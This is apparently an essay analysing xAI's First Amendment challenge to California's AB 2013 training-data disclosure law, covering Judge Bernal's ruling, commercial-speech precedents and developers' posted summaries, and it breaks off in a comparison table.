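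Food labels avoid most conflicts over recipes by omitting details. In the United States, they list ingredients in order of weight without giving exact amounts, and a manufacturer can write "natural flavors" without saying which. AB 2013 similarly allows general ranges for the number of data points. But it also requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of datasets and the purpose of any cleaning, while a cereal box doesn't say who supplied the oats or why the factory treated them in a certain way. xAI claims trade secrets over these details, among others.

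A summary is less informative to some readers than a product label. As Popular AI noted, the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works, so an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on a particular drawing may learn only where a dataset came from and when the data was collected.

The comparison with food labels is weakest on what a buyer can do with the information. Someone with a peanut allergy who reads "peanuts" on a packet knows not to eat the food. A buyer can rarely make such a clear decision from the name of a dataset, because a model's answers also depend on how the developer combined the data and fine-tuned the model. Two models trained on much the same text can behave quite differently. Specialists may still draw useful conclusions and pass them on to ordinary customers, as doctors and consumer magazines do with food labels, if developers'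 summaries are detailed enough to interpret.

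## Judge Bernal's view: probably commercial speech, and xAI had not proved its case

Judge Bernal agreed with California that the summaries give customers information about a product and are therefore probably commercial speech. He was much less sure that the state had good enough reasons to make developers publish them. He denied the injunction anyway, because xAI had shown only that it might win. This reasoning is the most questionable part of his ruling, since under the test he chose, California had to justify the law.

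### The order and its date

Judge Bernal issued the order on Wednesday 4 March 2026, nine days after the hearing. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) appeared at 23:28 GMT that day, and xAI's lawyers later cited the order under that date. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) and the Reuters report in Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) called it a Thursday order, and Jones Walker dated it 5 March. These sources seem to have confused the day the news spread with the day of the ruling.

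Judge Bernal ruled against xAI on all three constitutional claims. On takings, he found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry and had not shown that its own datasets were trade secrets. On vagueness, he thought the law's list of topics probably made "high-level summary" clear enough, although further evidence might change that.

xAI did win a preliminary point. California had argued that the company lacked standing, the right to bring the case at all, which requires a real injury or threat of one. After the hearing the judge asked the state for a further filing, and xAI complained, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026), that California had still not properly told the court whether it planned to enforce the law. PPC Land reports that the state's refusal to rule out enforcement helped xAI. The company had published a partial disclosure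 and plainly did not want to publish more, so the judge found a credible threat that California would act against it.

### Why strict scrutiny did not apply

The First Amendment analysis also began well for xAI. According to PPC Land, Judge Bernal classed AB 2013 as a direct disclosure requirement because it makes companies speak to the public rather than to a government agency. Under *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit's decision on Oregon's drug-pricing law, such a requirement generally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes strict scrutiny as the "default starting point" of his opinion.

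Courts usually identify commercial speech using *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a Supreme Court case about advertisements for contraceptives. They ask whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. A training data summary refers to a product, but it isn't an advertisement and xAI doesn't want to publish it. Judge Bernal treated the *Bolger* questions only as a guide. They suit companies that choose to advertise and rarely fit a company that speaks because the law requires it.

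He applied a broader test from *Stolfi*, where the Ninth Circuit had accepted that a required disclosure can be commercial even if it proposes no sale, as long as it informs people about their "actual or potential" transactions. "That is precisely what A.B. 2013 does," he wrote, in a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy. He said the public needs the information to decide whether to use xAI's model, or rely on its output, when other models are available. He added that the First Amendment protects commercial speech partly because consumers benefit from the free flow of commercial information.

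Both the presumption against California and the way around it therefore came from *Stolfi*. xAI told the Supreme Court that the judge "felt bound" by the Ninth Circuit's definition of commercial speech. As a district judge, he had little choice but to follow that definition.

He also had to follow *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which is less favorable to California. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the Ninth Circuit refused in that case to let the classification depend on whether speech may play a role in a consumer's decision to use a platform. Judge Bernal's remark about choosing between models comes close to the reasoning the appeals court rejected. LASST notes that he distinguished the case, and the two cases do differ, since AB 2013 mostly concerns how a product is made and not a company's opinions. But if that difference makes the summaries commercial, their usefulness to consumers cannot be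 the whole reason.

### The bias argument

Judge Bernal rejected xAI's argument that California's real target was the opinions of xAI's models. He pointed out that the harshest phrase xAI had quoted, about data "riddled with" biases, came from the California Labor Federation, not from any legislator or the law itself.

xAI had also quoted the phrase "identify and mitigate biases". Legislative staff had described the bill's benefits in much the same terms, so the same answer does not work for this phrase.

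His stronger answer was that nothing in the statute's text suggests that California was trying to influence what models produce or planned to "regulate or censor" them because of their training data. He also gave the example of a customer with no political motive who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on certain medical or scientific data, because that affects how far to trust it. He accepted that some people will use the summaries to avoid models they think have a political slant, but he saw this as one of many ways consumers are free to compare products.

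This is a good answer to the claim that the law itself favours a viewpoint. It is a less complete answer to xAI's fear that developers will quietly drop sources that officials dislike, because even a law that never mentions bias could have that effect. But xAI needed some evidence of such pressure, and its quotations showed at most what some of the bill's supporters hoped for.

### Central Hudson instead of Zauderer

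After deciding that the speech was probably commercial, Judge Bernal had to choose between the two more lenient tests, Zauderer and Central Hudson. He wrote that he "might be inclined" to find that AB 2013 met Zauderer's conditions, because the disclosures were factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, but he chose Central Hudson.

His reason was that the Supreme Court has applied Zauderer narrowly. The 1985 case concerned lawyers who advertised that clients would pay no fee unless they won. The Court let Ohio require the lawyers to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs, because the advertisement would otherwise mislead people. In *Milavetz v. United States* (2010), the Court noted that it had earlier applied Central Hudson to advertising statements that were not inherently misleading. AB 2013 does not depend on any advertisement, misleading or otherwise, so Judge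 Bernal thought it "even further afield" from the situation for which the Court had devised the lenient test.

California thus won the argument over commercial speech but had to meet the Central Hudson standard, which is more demanding than the one its supporters now want. Central Hudson gives a judge more room to ask whether the legislature required more disclosure than it needed. Sokhansanj and Arnold write that Judge Bernal examined AB 2013 more closely than courts have traditionally examined disclosure rules for business.

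In this part of the order, Judge Bernal wrote that "Plaintiff contends" that *Zauderer* provides the right standard. This is puzzling because xAI was the plaintiff, and its motion did not cite *Zauderer*. The motion argued for strict scrutiny or, failing that, some other form of heightened scrutiny, and xAI has since opposed the *Zauderer* test.

The simplest explanation is that he meant to write "Defendant". However, PPC Land reported that California had argued for Central Hudson, so the state may have raised Zauderer only as an alternative. Or xAI may have argued that the law would fail even under Zauderer. xAI's argument about controversy, which LASST says it has since dropped, lends this some support. In either case, xAI was not asking for lenient review, and the sentence did not affect the result because the judge rejected Zauderer.

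Some accounts of the ruling misdescribe the role of Zauderer. PPC Land called it a "stricter" test that xAI had urged, but it is the easiest of the three tests for the state to meet. Jones Walker wrote that the judge applied Zauderer, but he considered it and set it aside.

### What he left open

Judge Bernal was sceptical of xAI's claim that the summaries might have no value to consumers. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from information about its datasets. But he named three questions that he could not yet answer.

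Judge Bernal thought xAI might still be able to show that high-level summaries have "limited utility" for important decisions. His remark about credulity rejected only the most extreme form of xAI's argument, since a summary can help some people and still do little for most customers.

He also left open whether AB 2013 is more extensive than necessary. Since a 1989 Supreme Court decision, this part of the Central Hudson test has required a reasonable fit between the law and its purpose, not the least restrictive law possible. AB 2013 accepts summaries and general ranges, which supports California's case, but it has no trade secret exemption and covers old models, which supports xAI's.

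The remaining question was whether California wants anything more than to satisfy "consumer curiosity", which is generally not a substantial enough interest. Judge Bernal wrote that the litigation "may reveal" that the state's interests go beyond "transparency for its own sake". This is hard to reconcile with his reasons for classifying the speech as commercial. There, he was confident that people needed the summaries to choose between models, and he gave the example of someone checking whether a model was reliable for medical questions. That person is trying to avoid a bad choice, which is more than curiosity. The Ninth Circuit had also accepted in *Stolfi* that a state has a substantial interest in reducing the gap between what sellers and buyers know. Judge Bernal could have relied on the same interest here, but he wrote that it "remains to be seen".

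For these reasons he saw only a "distinct possibility", not a likelihood, that xAI would win under Central Hudson. As PPC Land notes, the company can now gather evidence through discovery, in which each side obtains documents and testimony from the other. It can then ask for an injunction again, seek judgment without a trial, or go to trial.

### Who had to prove what

Central Hudson puts the burden of proof on the government, as Judge Bernal acknowledged when he wrote that "the State must establish" that its law passes the test, but the test for a preliminary injunction puts the burden on the plaintiff. If the judge lacks the information to decide whether the law is justified, the Central Hudson rule seems to favour xAI, while the injunction rule seems to favour California.

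The Supreme Court resolved this conflict in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006). A small religious group wanted to use a hallucinogenic tea in its ceremonies, and a federal statute required the government to justify forbidding it. The evidence about the risks was evenly balanced. The justices unanimously rejected the government's argument that a tie should defeat the injunction because the group had asked for it. They held that the burdens at the injunction stage follow the burdens at trial, so the government had to show that it could probably justify the ban. They relied on an earlier free speech case about a law against online pornography, which suggests the rule is not limited to religion.

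On a speech claim, the company must therefore first show that the law restricts or compels its speech. The government must then show that it can probably justify the law. If it cannot, the company has shown that it will probably win. An undecided judge generally denies an injunction, but that rule does not apply when the doubt is about something the government has to prove.

| Question | Who has to persuade the judge | Judge Bernal's answer |
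|---|---|---|
| Does AB 2013 compel xAI to speak? | xAI | Yes |
| Are the summaries noncommercial speech? | xAI, in his view | Probably not |
| Does the law directly advance a substantial interest? | California | He rejected xAI's claim that the summaries are useless, but left doubts about the interest and how far they serve it |
| Is the law no more extensive than necessary? | California | Too early to tell |
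| Would an injunction be justified overall? | xAI | No, because xAI had not shown that it would probably win |

Judge Bernal wrote that xAI had "failed to carry its burden" of showing that the speech was noncommercial. It is debatable whether xAI bore that burden, but his treatment of commercial speech raises little difficulty because the classification was largely a question of law, and he gave reasons for it that did not depend on a lack of evidence.

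Judge Bernal's Central Hudson analysis is less convincing. He found the information "insufficient" and counted this against xAI, although two of the gaps concerned matters that California had to establish. His remark that the litigation might reveal a better state interest is the hardest to defend, because the state knows why it passed the law and had a chance to explain this in February. xAI made essentially this objection on appeal.

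In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit reversed a judge's refusal to grant an injunction because it found that California's reporting requirements were probably not narrowly tailored to the state's goal. The weakness of the state's justification was enough to make X Corp. likely to succeed. That case involved strict scrutiny, which requires California to prove much more than Central Hudson does, but the state has to defend its law under both tests.

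The Zauderer test would not move the burden of proof to xAI either, though it would make California's task easier. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that under a relaxed standard the company "has not shown" a violation, but in *NIFLA v. Becerra* the Supreme Court required California to prove that its notice for pregnancy centres was neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

Judge Bernal's result is easier to defend than his explanation. He had given a plausible account of how customers could use the summaries, and under *Stolfi* he may not have needed much more. xAI itself complains that the Ninth Circuit let Oregon rely on common sense in that case, without empirical evidence that its disclosure law would lower drug prices. On that approach, Judge Bernal could have denied the injunction because California could probably justify AB 2013. An appeals court may uphold a ruling on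 grounds the trial judge did not give, so the Ninth Circuit could still make that finding itself.

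## The first disagreement: whether training data summaries are commercial speech, and which test applies

Whether the summaries are commercial speech will probably decide xAI's free speech claim, because California has a reasonable case under either test for commercial speech but would struggle under strict scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit decides questions of law afresh, so it can reject Judge Bernal's answers. It must follow earlier decisions, but most of those concern advertisements and warnings, and none concerns a document quite like a training data summary.

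### What the Supreme Court has decided

The Supreme Court devised this test in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980) to judge a ban on advertising. During an energy shortage, New York's utility regulator had banned electric companies from running advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity, and it kept the ban after the shortage ended. The Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban served it, but struck the ban down because it also covered advertisements for efficient services that would not have raised total consumption. The Court mentioned compulsory disclosure only as a milder alternative, suggesting that the regulator could require advertisements to include information about efficiency and cost.

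In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Court dealt with both kinds of rule. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had run newspaper advertisements seeking clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. Ohio disciplined him for printing a drawing of the device, for giving legal advice in an advertisement, and for failing to mention that clients who lost might owe court costs. The Court applied the *Central Hudson* test to the drawing and the advice, and ruled for Zauderer on both. It applied a more lenient standard to the omission about costs and ruled for Ohio, reasoning that an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding such facts.

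The split result supports the distinction that California's supporters draw between restrictions and required disclosures, although Ohio was correcting a misleading advertisement.

Both sides can find support in *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010). A federal statute required firms that help people with bankruptcy, including law firms, to identify themselves in their advertisements as debt relief agencies. The Court upheld the requirement under *Zauderer* because the advertisements were inherently misleading, since they promised relief from debt without mentioning bankruptcy, and because the statute required the firms to add information without otherwise limiting what they could say.

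The passage of *Milavetz* that Judge Bernal relied on refers to *In re R.M.J.*, an earlier case about a Missouri rule that limited how lawyers could describe their practices. Because that rule restricted speech, the case doesn't show that *Central Hudson* governs compelled disclosure.

Companies challenging disclosure laws most often cite *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. A majority of five refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. The majority found that the notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny, so it did not need to apply a stricter test. xAI, however, told Judge Bernal that the notice requirement had triggered strict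 scrutiny.

Another notice in the same case shows that the lenient test can be hard to pass. California required unlicensed centres to state, in up to thirteen languages, that they had no medical licence. The Court assumed that Zauderer might apply and still ruled against the state, because it had offered only a hypothetical justification for a burdensome rule.

The majority in *NIFLA* also wrote that it did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings "or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products". In a footnote to its Supreme Court brief, xAI acknowledges that the lenient test may cover health and safety warnings, but it omits the second category, which describes a training data summary fairly well.

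None of these decisions establishes which test applies to a disclosure that neither corrects nor accompanies an advertisement, because the Supreme Court has not had to decide that question.

### How the Ninth Circuit extended the lenient test

The Ninth Circuit has been less cautious. Berkeley, California, required shops to warn customers that carrying a mobile phone in a pocket or bra might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the wireless industry argued that *Zauderer* did not apply because nobody had deceived the customers. The court held that a city may require disclosures for reasons other than preventing deception, if its interest is more than trivial. It found the warning literally true, and uncontroversial because it did not make shops take sides in a heated political dispute.

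An eleven-judge panel confirmed this wider use of Zauderer in *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019), but blocked San Francisco's requirement that health warnings fill at least a fifth of any advertisement for sugary drinks. The judges found the requirement unduly burdensome because the city's own evidence suggested that a warning half that size would work.

*National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023) concerned a cancer warning for glyphosate, a common weedkiller. An agency of the World Health Organization had called it probably carcinogenic, while the US Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators disagreed. Two of the three judges held that California could not present one side of a scientific dispute as plain fact. Because the warning was not "purely factual and uncontroversial", they applied Central Hudson instead of Zauderer, and the warning failed.

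Under these decisions, the Ninth Circuit starts with *Zauderer* when a law compels commercial speech and moves to *Central Hudson* if the disclosure is nonfactual or controversial. Judge Bernal's reason for not applying *Zauderer* was much the same as an objection the Ninth Circuit rejected in *CTIA*. A district judge must follow the Ninth Circuit on such a point, so his choice of test looks doubtful.

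A narrower argument against using *Zauderer* here is that AB 2013 applies whether or not a developer advertises. Berkeley's warning reached customers in a shop and San Francisco's appeared on advertisements, so both reached people to whom a company was already trying to sell something. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., drew a similar line in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), which confined *Zauderer* to advertising and the point of sale. That case concerned a rule requiring companies to say on their own websites whether their products contained minerals that might finance war in the Congo. xAI cites the decision, which closely resembles its own case because both involve website disclosures, but it does not bind courts in California.

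LASST argues that even the Supreme Court no longer limits the test to misleading advertising. The laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) made social-media platforms tell users why they had removed posts, which had nothing to do with false advertising. When the justices sent the cases back, they cited *Zauderer* and told the lower courts to ask whether the disclosures "unduly burden expression". This helps California a little, but the justices were describing the next steps in those cases and did not rule on how far the test extends.

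xAI would prefer neither test. In its Supreme Court brief, xAI calls it a "category error" to apply Central Hudson to compelled speech at all, since the Supreme Court has used the test only for restrictions. It relies on a 2003 decision of the Sixth Circuit about compulsory payments for pork advertising, which the Supreme Court later set aside on other grounds. The argument is open to the justices. A Ninth Circuit panel can hardly accept it, because that court has now applied Central Hudson to compelled speech in *Wheat Growers* and again in its decision on Oregon's drug prices.

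### *X Corp.* and *Stolfi* side by side

All of this assumes that the summaries are commercial speech. The two closest precedents, Ninth Circuit decisions a year apart, support different answers to that question.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Elon Musk's social-media company challenged California's Assembly Bill 587. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, the law required platforms to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and to provide figures on the posts they had flagged. Three judges agreed that the law probably compelled noncommercial speech and would probably fail strict scrutiny.

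*PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025) upheld a 2018 Oregon law on drug prices by two votes to one. According to the news site PYMNTS, the law covers drugs that cost more than $100 a month or have risen steeply in price. Manufacturers must report prices and revenue. The state's rule, quoted in Morgan (2026), *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge*, also requires "a narrative description and explanation of all major financial and nonfinancial factors" behind a price increase.

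| | *X Corp. v. Bonta* | *PhRMA v. Stolfi* | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Policies on contested kinds of post | Drug prices and the reasons for raising them | Training data, under twelve topics |
| Who receives the information | The attorney general, who publishes the reports | A state agency, which publishes much of the information | The public, on the developer's website |
| Type of speech | Probably noncommercial | Commercial | Probably commercial, according to Judge Bernal |
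| Test | Strict scrutiny | Central Hudson | Central Hudson, according to Judge Bernal |
| Result for the state | Probably loses | Wins | No injunction |

California's supporters distinguish *X Corp.* by separating facts from opinions. In that case, the Ninth Circuit accepted that a platform's existing terms of service might be commercial speech, but it objected to making the platform reveal its opinions about those policies and its reasons for them, which it called "different in character and kind". LASST argues that AB 2013 requires facts, because a dataset's size or collection date is not an opinion.

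This is convincing for most of the twelve topics. But *Stolfi* makes the line harder to draw, because Oregon also requires reasons, and drug prices are politically controversial in the United States. Together, the two decisions suggest that what matters is how closely the reasons relate to a sale. A price is part of the sale itself, while a platform's definition of extremism is much further from any sale and concerns politics. A developer's reasons for choosing a dataset fall somewhere in between.

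The Ninth Circuit's definition of commercial speech also widened between the two decisions. In *X Corp.*, it covered speech that communicates "the terms of an actual or potential transaction". In *Stolfi*, as Judge Bernal quoted it, the information had only to be *about* such a transaction. This matters for AB 2013 because a Grok subscriber agrees to terms such as a price and conditions of use, and the training data is not among them. It is much easier to describe the training data as information about what the subscriber is getting.

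Even *Stolfi* doesn't fit AB 2013 perfectly. The court described Oregon's reports as "product-specific economic information". LASST quotes the full phrase when it sets out the law, but replaces "economic" with an ellipsis when it applies the phrase to AB 2013. This is similar to xAI's omission of "usually" from a quotation, which LASST pointed out. Training data is specific to a product, but few of the twelve topics are economic in any ordinary sense, except perhaps whether the developer bought or licensed the data. The omission probably doesn't defeat LASST's argument, because the Ninth Circuit has treated warnings about radiation and sugar as commercial speech, and those aren't economic either.

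xAI's way of distinguishing *Stolfi*, which is that Oregon's companies report to an agency and not to the public, has some basis in that decision's presumption of strict scrutiny for public disclosures. LASST answers that this has nothing to do with the definition of commercial speech, and that Oregon's agency publishes what it receives anyway. *X Corp.* supports that answer. The platforms in that case also reported to a state official and still received strict scrutiny, so the recipient cannot be what separates the two precedents. If anything, product information seems more commercial when a company gives it to customers than when it files it with a regulator.

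California therefore has the better of the comparison, so long as the topics really do call for facts.

### The climate ruling of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, nine days before it heard xAI's appeal, the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, another case about what California may make companies disclose. It concerns two climate laws from 2023. Senate Bill 253 (SB 253) requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Senate Bill 261 (SB 261) requires those with more than $500 million to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

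Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines the three kinds of emissions in SB 253. Scope 1 emissions come from sources a company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and vans. Scope 2 emissions come from the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 emissions are the other indirect emissions of its suppliers and customers.

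District judge Otis Wright had treated both laws as regulations of commercial speech and refused to suspend either. A divided appeals panel agreed with him only in part. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, in which Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote that Scope 1 and 2 reports are commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations and bear on investors' decisions. The reports "function like product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may signal lower returns. They also do not make a company accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy.

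The majority found that Scope 3 reports are not commercial speech because they concern the conduct of others and are "insufficiently tethered" to the company's own operations and to investment in it. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and found the link with investors' decisions "too attenuated". It held that SB 261 is probably unconstitutional as a whole because the law makes companies give "subjective ideological assessments" and answer a speculative and contested policy question.

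This ruling gives California a good new argument. A developer's account of the data it used states facts about its own operations, and customers have a more direct interest in how a product was made than investors have in a company's emissions. The court also accepted again that a state has a substantial interest in reducing the gap between what companies know and what others know. Above all, the ruling weakens xAI's complaint that the Ninth Circuit's definition of commercial speech has no limit. If any information that might influence a decision counted as commercial speech, Scope 3 emissions disclosures would have counted too, because some investors care about them.

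xAI can use the limit as well. Training data is largely other people's work, so the company might compare a list of its sources to a report on its suppliers. The comparison is weak for most topics, because a developer chooses its own datasets and generally knows where it got them. It is better for facts that only someone else may know, such as when the compiler of an old dataset gathered the material. xAI might also point out that California had evidence for its emissions rule, including studies that found reductions of about 7 to 8 per cent where governments had made Scope 1 and 2 reporting compulsory. AB 2013 took effect less than a year ago, so nobody could have comparable evidence about its results.

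The majority found that Scope 1 and 2 reporting probably passes intermediate scrutiny under Central Hudson, so it did not decide whether the more lenient Zauderer test applied. The panel in xAI's case could also leave that question open if it thinks AB 2013 passes Central Hudson.

The ruling may not last. Judge Mark Bennett, who had joined the decision in *X Corp.*, dissented in part. WilmerHale expected a request for rehearing by a larger panel, with the request due around 23 November, and thought the Supreme Court might take an interest. The majority sent the case back to Judge Wright to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can operate without Scope 3.

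### Three topics under the precedents and tests

Suppose a developer trained a chatbot on three datasets: a copy of much of the public web, an archive licensed from a newspaper group, and past conversations with its own users. AB 2013 requires the developer to address, among other things, the sources or owners of the datasets, how the datasets further the chatbot's intended purpose, and whether they include copyrighted material. The table gives the likely results.

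| | Sources or owners | How the data furthers the purpose | Copyrighted material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under *Stolfi* | Commercial | Probably commercial, since Oregon also requires reasons | Commercial |
| Under *X Corp.* | Probably commercial | Noncommercial if the state wants opinions on contested matters | Probably commercial |
| Zauderer test | Probably passes | Passes if a general answer is enough | Probably passes |
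| Central Hudson test | Probably passes, less clearly if the state insists on names | Doubtful if the state insists on detailed reasons | Probably passes |
| Strict scrutiny | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably fails |

The developer can disclose its sources in one sentence that names the web, the newspaper group and its own users. That sentence is true, takes no position, and describes the developer's own choices, so it is commercial speech under *Stolfi* and very different from the reports in *X Corp.* Under *Zauderer*, xAI would say that naming a source is unduly burdensome because it helps competitors. But the Ninth Circuit and the Supreme Court have looked mainly at whether a requirement discourages or crowds out other speech, as San Francisco's large warning did, and a line on a web page doesn't stop the developer from saying anything else.

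xAI has a stronger argument under Central Hudson. If the state wants the newspaper group's name, xAI can argue that customers would learn nearly as much from "a licensed news archive", while its rivals would learn less. That may not be enough, since the test requires only a reasonable fit. It probably would be enough under strict scrutiny, because the state would have to show that no less intrusive rule would work.

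AB 2013 requires developers to say whether their training data includes copyrighted material. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes an article or takes a photograph, so any large copy of the web contains protected work, and a developer that trained on one would have to answer yes. That answer takes no side in the lawsuits over such training, whereas the cancer warning required in *Wheat Growers* was itself in dispute. Whether a particular dataset contains copyrighted material could be disputed, for instance if it consists of text generated by another AI system, because the law on who owns such text is unsettled. But if a summary covers all the datasets together, one clear example of copyrighted material is enough to make the answer yes.

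Nearly every developer of a large chatbot would have to give the same answer on this topic, which makes it harder to show under Central Hudson that the answer helps customers choose.

Purpose is the hardest topic for the state, and how hard depends on how much detail the law demands. The developer could write that the datasets teach the chatbot to produce fluent text and answer questions about current events, which is a fact about the product. Or it could explain that it gave the newspaper archive more weight than web forum posts because it considers professional journalists more reliable. Many Americans would dispute that journalists are more reliable, and some of them choose their chatbot accordingly. A law that forced the developer to give that explanation would come close to what the Ninth Circuit rejected in *X Corp.*, and perhaps to the "subjective" assessments it rejected in the climate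 case.

xAI raised this uncertainty in its motion. It asked whether it must reveal its internal strategies for valuing individual datasets or could simply state that the data makes its models more effective. LASST replies that there is no controversy about what AI systems are for or why developers clean data. That is true of the short answer and much less so of the long one.

If California did require developers to explain why they chose their data, Oregon's law would be its best precedent, because the Ninth Circuit allowed Oregon to ask for reasons. California would still have trouble defending the requirement. Zauderer would not apply, because an opinion about the reliability of journalists is not purely factual. Under Central Hudson, the state would have to explain why customers need to know the developer's reasoning as well as the data it used.

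California could avoid most of this by accepting the short answer, which is also the more natural reading of a law that requires only a "high-level summary". Because xAI is challenging the law as applied to itself, it would need to show that the state would probably demand more from it. If a court still found this one topic unconstitutional, it could in principle suspend that topic and leave the other eleven in force, provided it thought the law could work without it.

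### *Stolfi* at the Supreme Court

California's argument depends heavily on *Stolfi*, a Ninth Circuit decision that the Supreme Court may yet overturn. The drug companies' petition challenging that decision, No. 25-1018, is now called *PhRMA v. O'Day* because a different official runs the Oregon department that enforces the law.

The Court has not suspended that decision. The docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day* (2026) shows that in a related filing, number 25A806, the companies asked only for thirty more days to file their petition. Justice Elena Kagan granted the request on 12 January 2026. A footnote in LASST's brief mistakenly describes the filing as a pending application for a stay.

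The docket also suggests that someone at the Court took the petition seriously. Oregon at first chose not to respond, as parties often do when they expect the justices to turn a case down. On 30 March, four days after xAI filed its supporting brief, the Court asked Oregon for a response. Oregon responded in late May, and in June the Court asked for advice from the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court.

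Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation who opposes Oregon's law, quotes an estimate that the Court hears 70 to 75 per cent of the cases in which it asks for the Solicitor General's advice. That seems high, and much will depend on what the Solicitor General recommends. Georgetown Law's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* lists the petition as still pending.

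If the Supreme Court declines to hear *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit's ruling will remain the law in the circuit's nine western states. If the Court takes the case, a decision is unlikely before 2027, and the ruling will bind Ninth Circuit panels until then.

The Supreme Court might confine commercial speech to speech that proposes a transaction. The summaries would then not be commercial speech, and AB 2013 would face strict scrutiny unless the Court made a separate exception for facts about products, as the sentence in *NIFLA* suggests it might. The Court might instead accept the Ninth Circuit's definition but require a better reason for a disclosure than customers' need for information. California would then have to rely on the more specific interests that AB 2013's supporters have named, such as privacy and copyright.

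Justice Brett Kavanaugh has shown some sympathy for that second approach. As a judge on the appeals court in Washington, D.C., he voted in 2014 to uphold labels that tell shoppers which country their meat comes from. But he wrote separately that an interest in giving consumers information could not be enough to justify a disclosure requirement, because then there would be "no end" to what governments could make manufacturers disclose. He upheld the labels because Congress had a long history of requiring them and wanted to support American producers. California cannot claim a comparable history for training data. xAI quotes Kavanaugh twice in its brief.

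The Court could also rule only on laws that require companies to report to a state agency, and leave open laws that require them to address the public. *CTIA* and *American Beverage* would then matter more, since both concerned messages that companies had to deliver to their customers. The petition concerns intermediate scrutiny, not *Zauderer*, so even a ruling for Oregon might not settle which of the two easier tests applies to AB 2013. The Ninth Circuit could settle that for California by holding in xAI's case that *CTIA* covers a disclosure made apart from any advertisement or sale.

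## The second disagreement: whether the summaries tell consumers anything useful

If the summaries are commercial speech and the Central Hudson test applies, California has to show that they benefit people. Judge Bernal did not believe that they could be worthless to every consumer, but he left open whether they help with important decisions. Developers have been posting summaries since the start of the year, so we can now compare both sides' predictions with real documents. The posted summaries are thin enough to support much of what xAI says about them, but they don't show that fuller ones would be equally useless.

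### Ingredients and test results

xAI argues that only its competitors can do anything with details about datasets, and that its model cards serve buyers better. A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report how it performed in tests and what it is suitable for. California replies, according to Popular AI, that the summaries help people compare systems and work out where a model's biases or limitations might come from. Its supporters add that a business needs to know whether a product could expose it to legal claims.

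xAI has a point about reliability, and one of its own publications illustrates it. xAI (2025) put its AB 2013 summary at the end of a long PDF about safety. Earlier in the PDF, the company set a condition for releasing a model: the rate of dishonest answers must be below one half on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. That is not a demanding limit, but a customer who wonders whether to believe Grok learns something from it. The same customer learns very little about reliability from the statement, some pages later, that xAI trained Grok on "publicly available Internet data".

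Test scores don't show whether the developer paid for its data or trained on its customers' conversations. Many developers also publish no model card, though the large companies generally do. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, cite an analysis of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 44.2 per cent of the models had a card. When there is a card, a buyer can read it alongside the summary, so the useful comparison is between having both and having only the card.

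### What the developers have posted

*AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (PYMNTS, 2026) described the first summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad accounts without details about particular datasets, and that description is still fair.

The table compares three developers on seven of the twelve topics. For OpenAI it uses OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* as it stood in August 2026, and for xAI the document of December 2025. The entries for Anthropic come from quotations in a critical essay, Johnston's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*

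| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, partners, users, human trainers, synthetic data | The web and commercial providers; under another topic, also labelling services, users who opt in and its own data | Public internet data, third parties, contractors, its own data, and users (except for Grok 1) |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" | "Trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" |
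| Types of data points | Text, images, audio, audiovisual content | Text, images, human preferences, safety and adversarial data | None listed |
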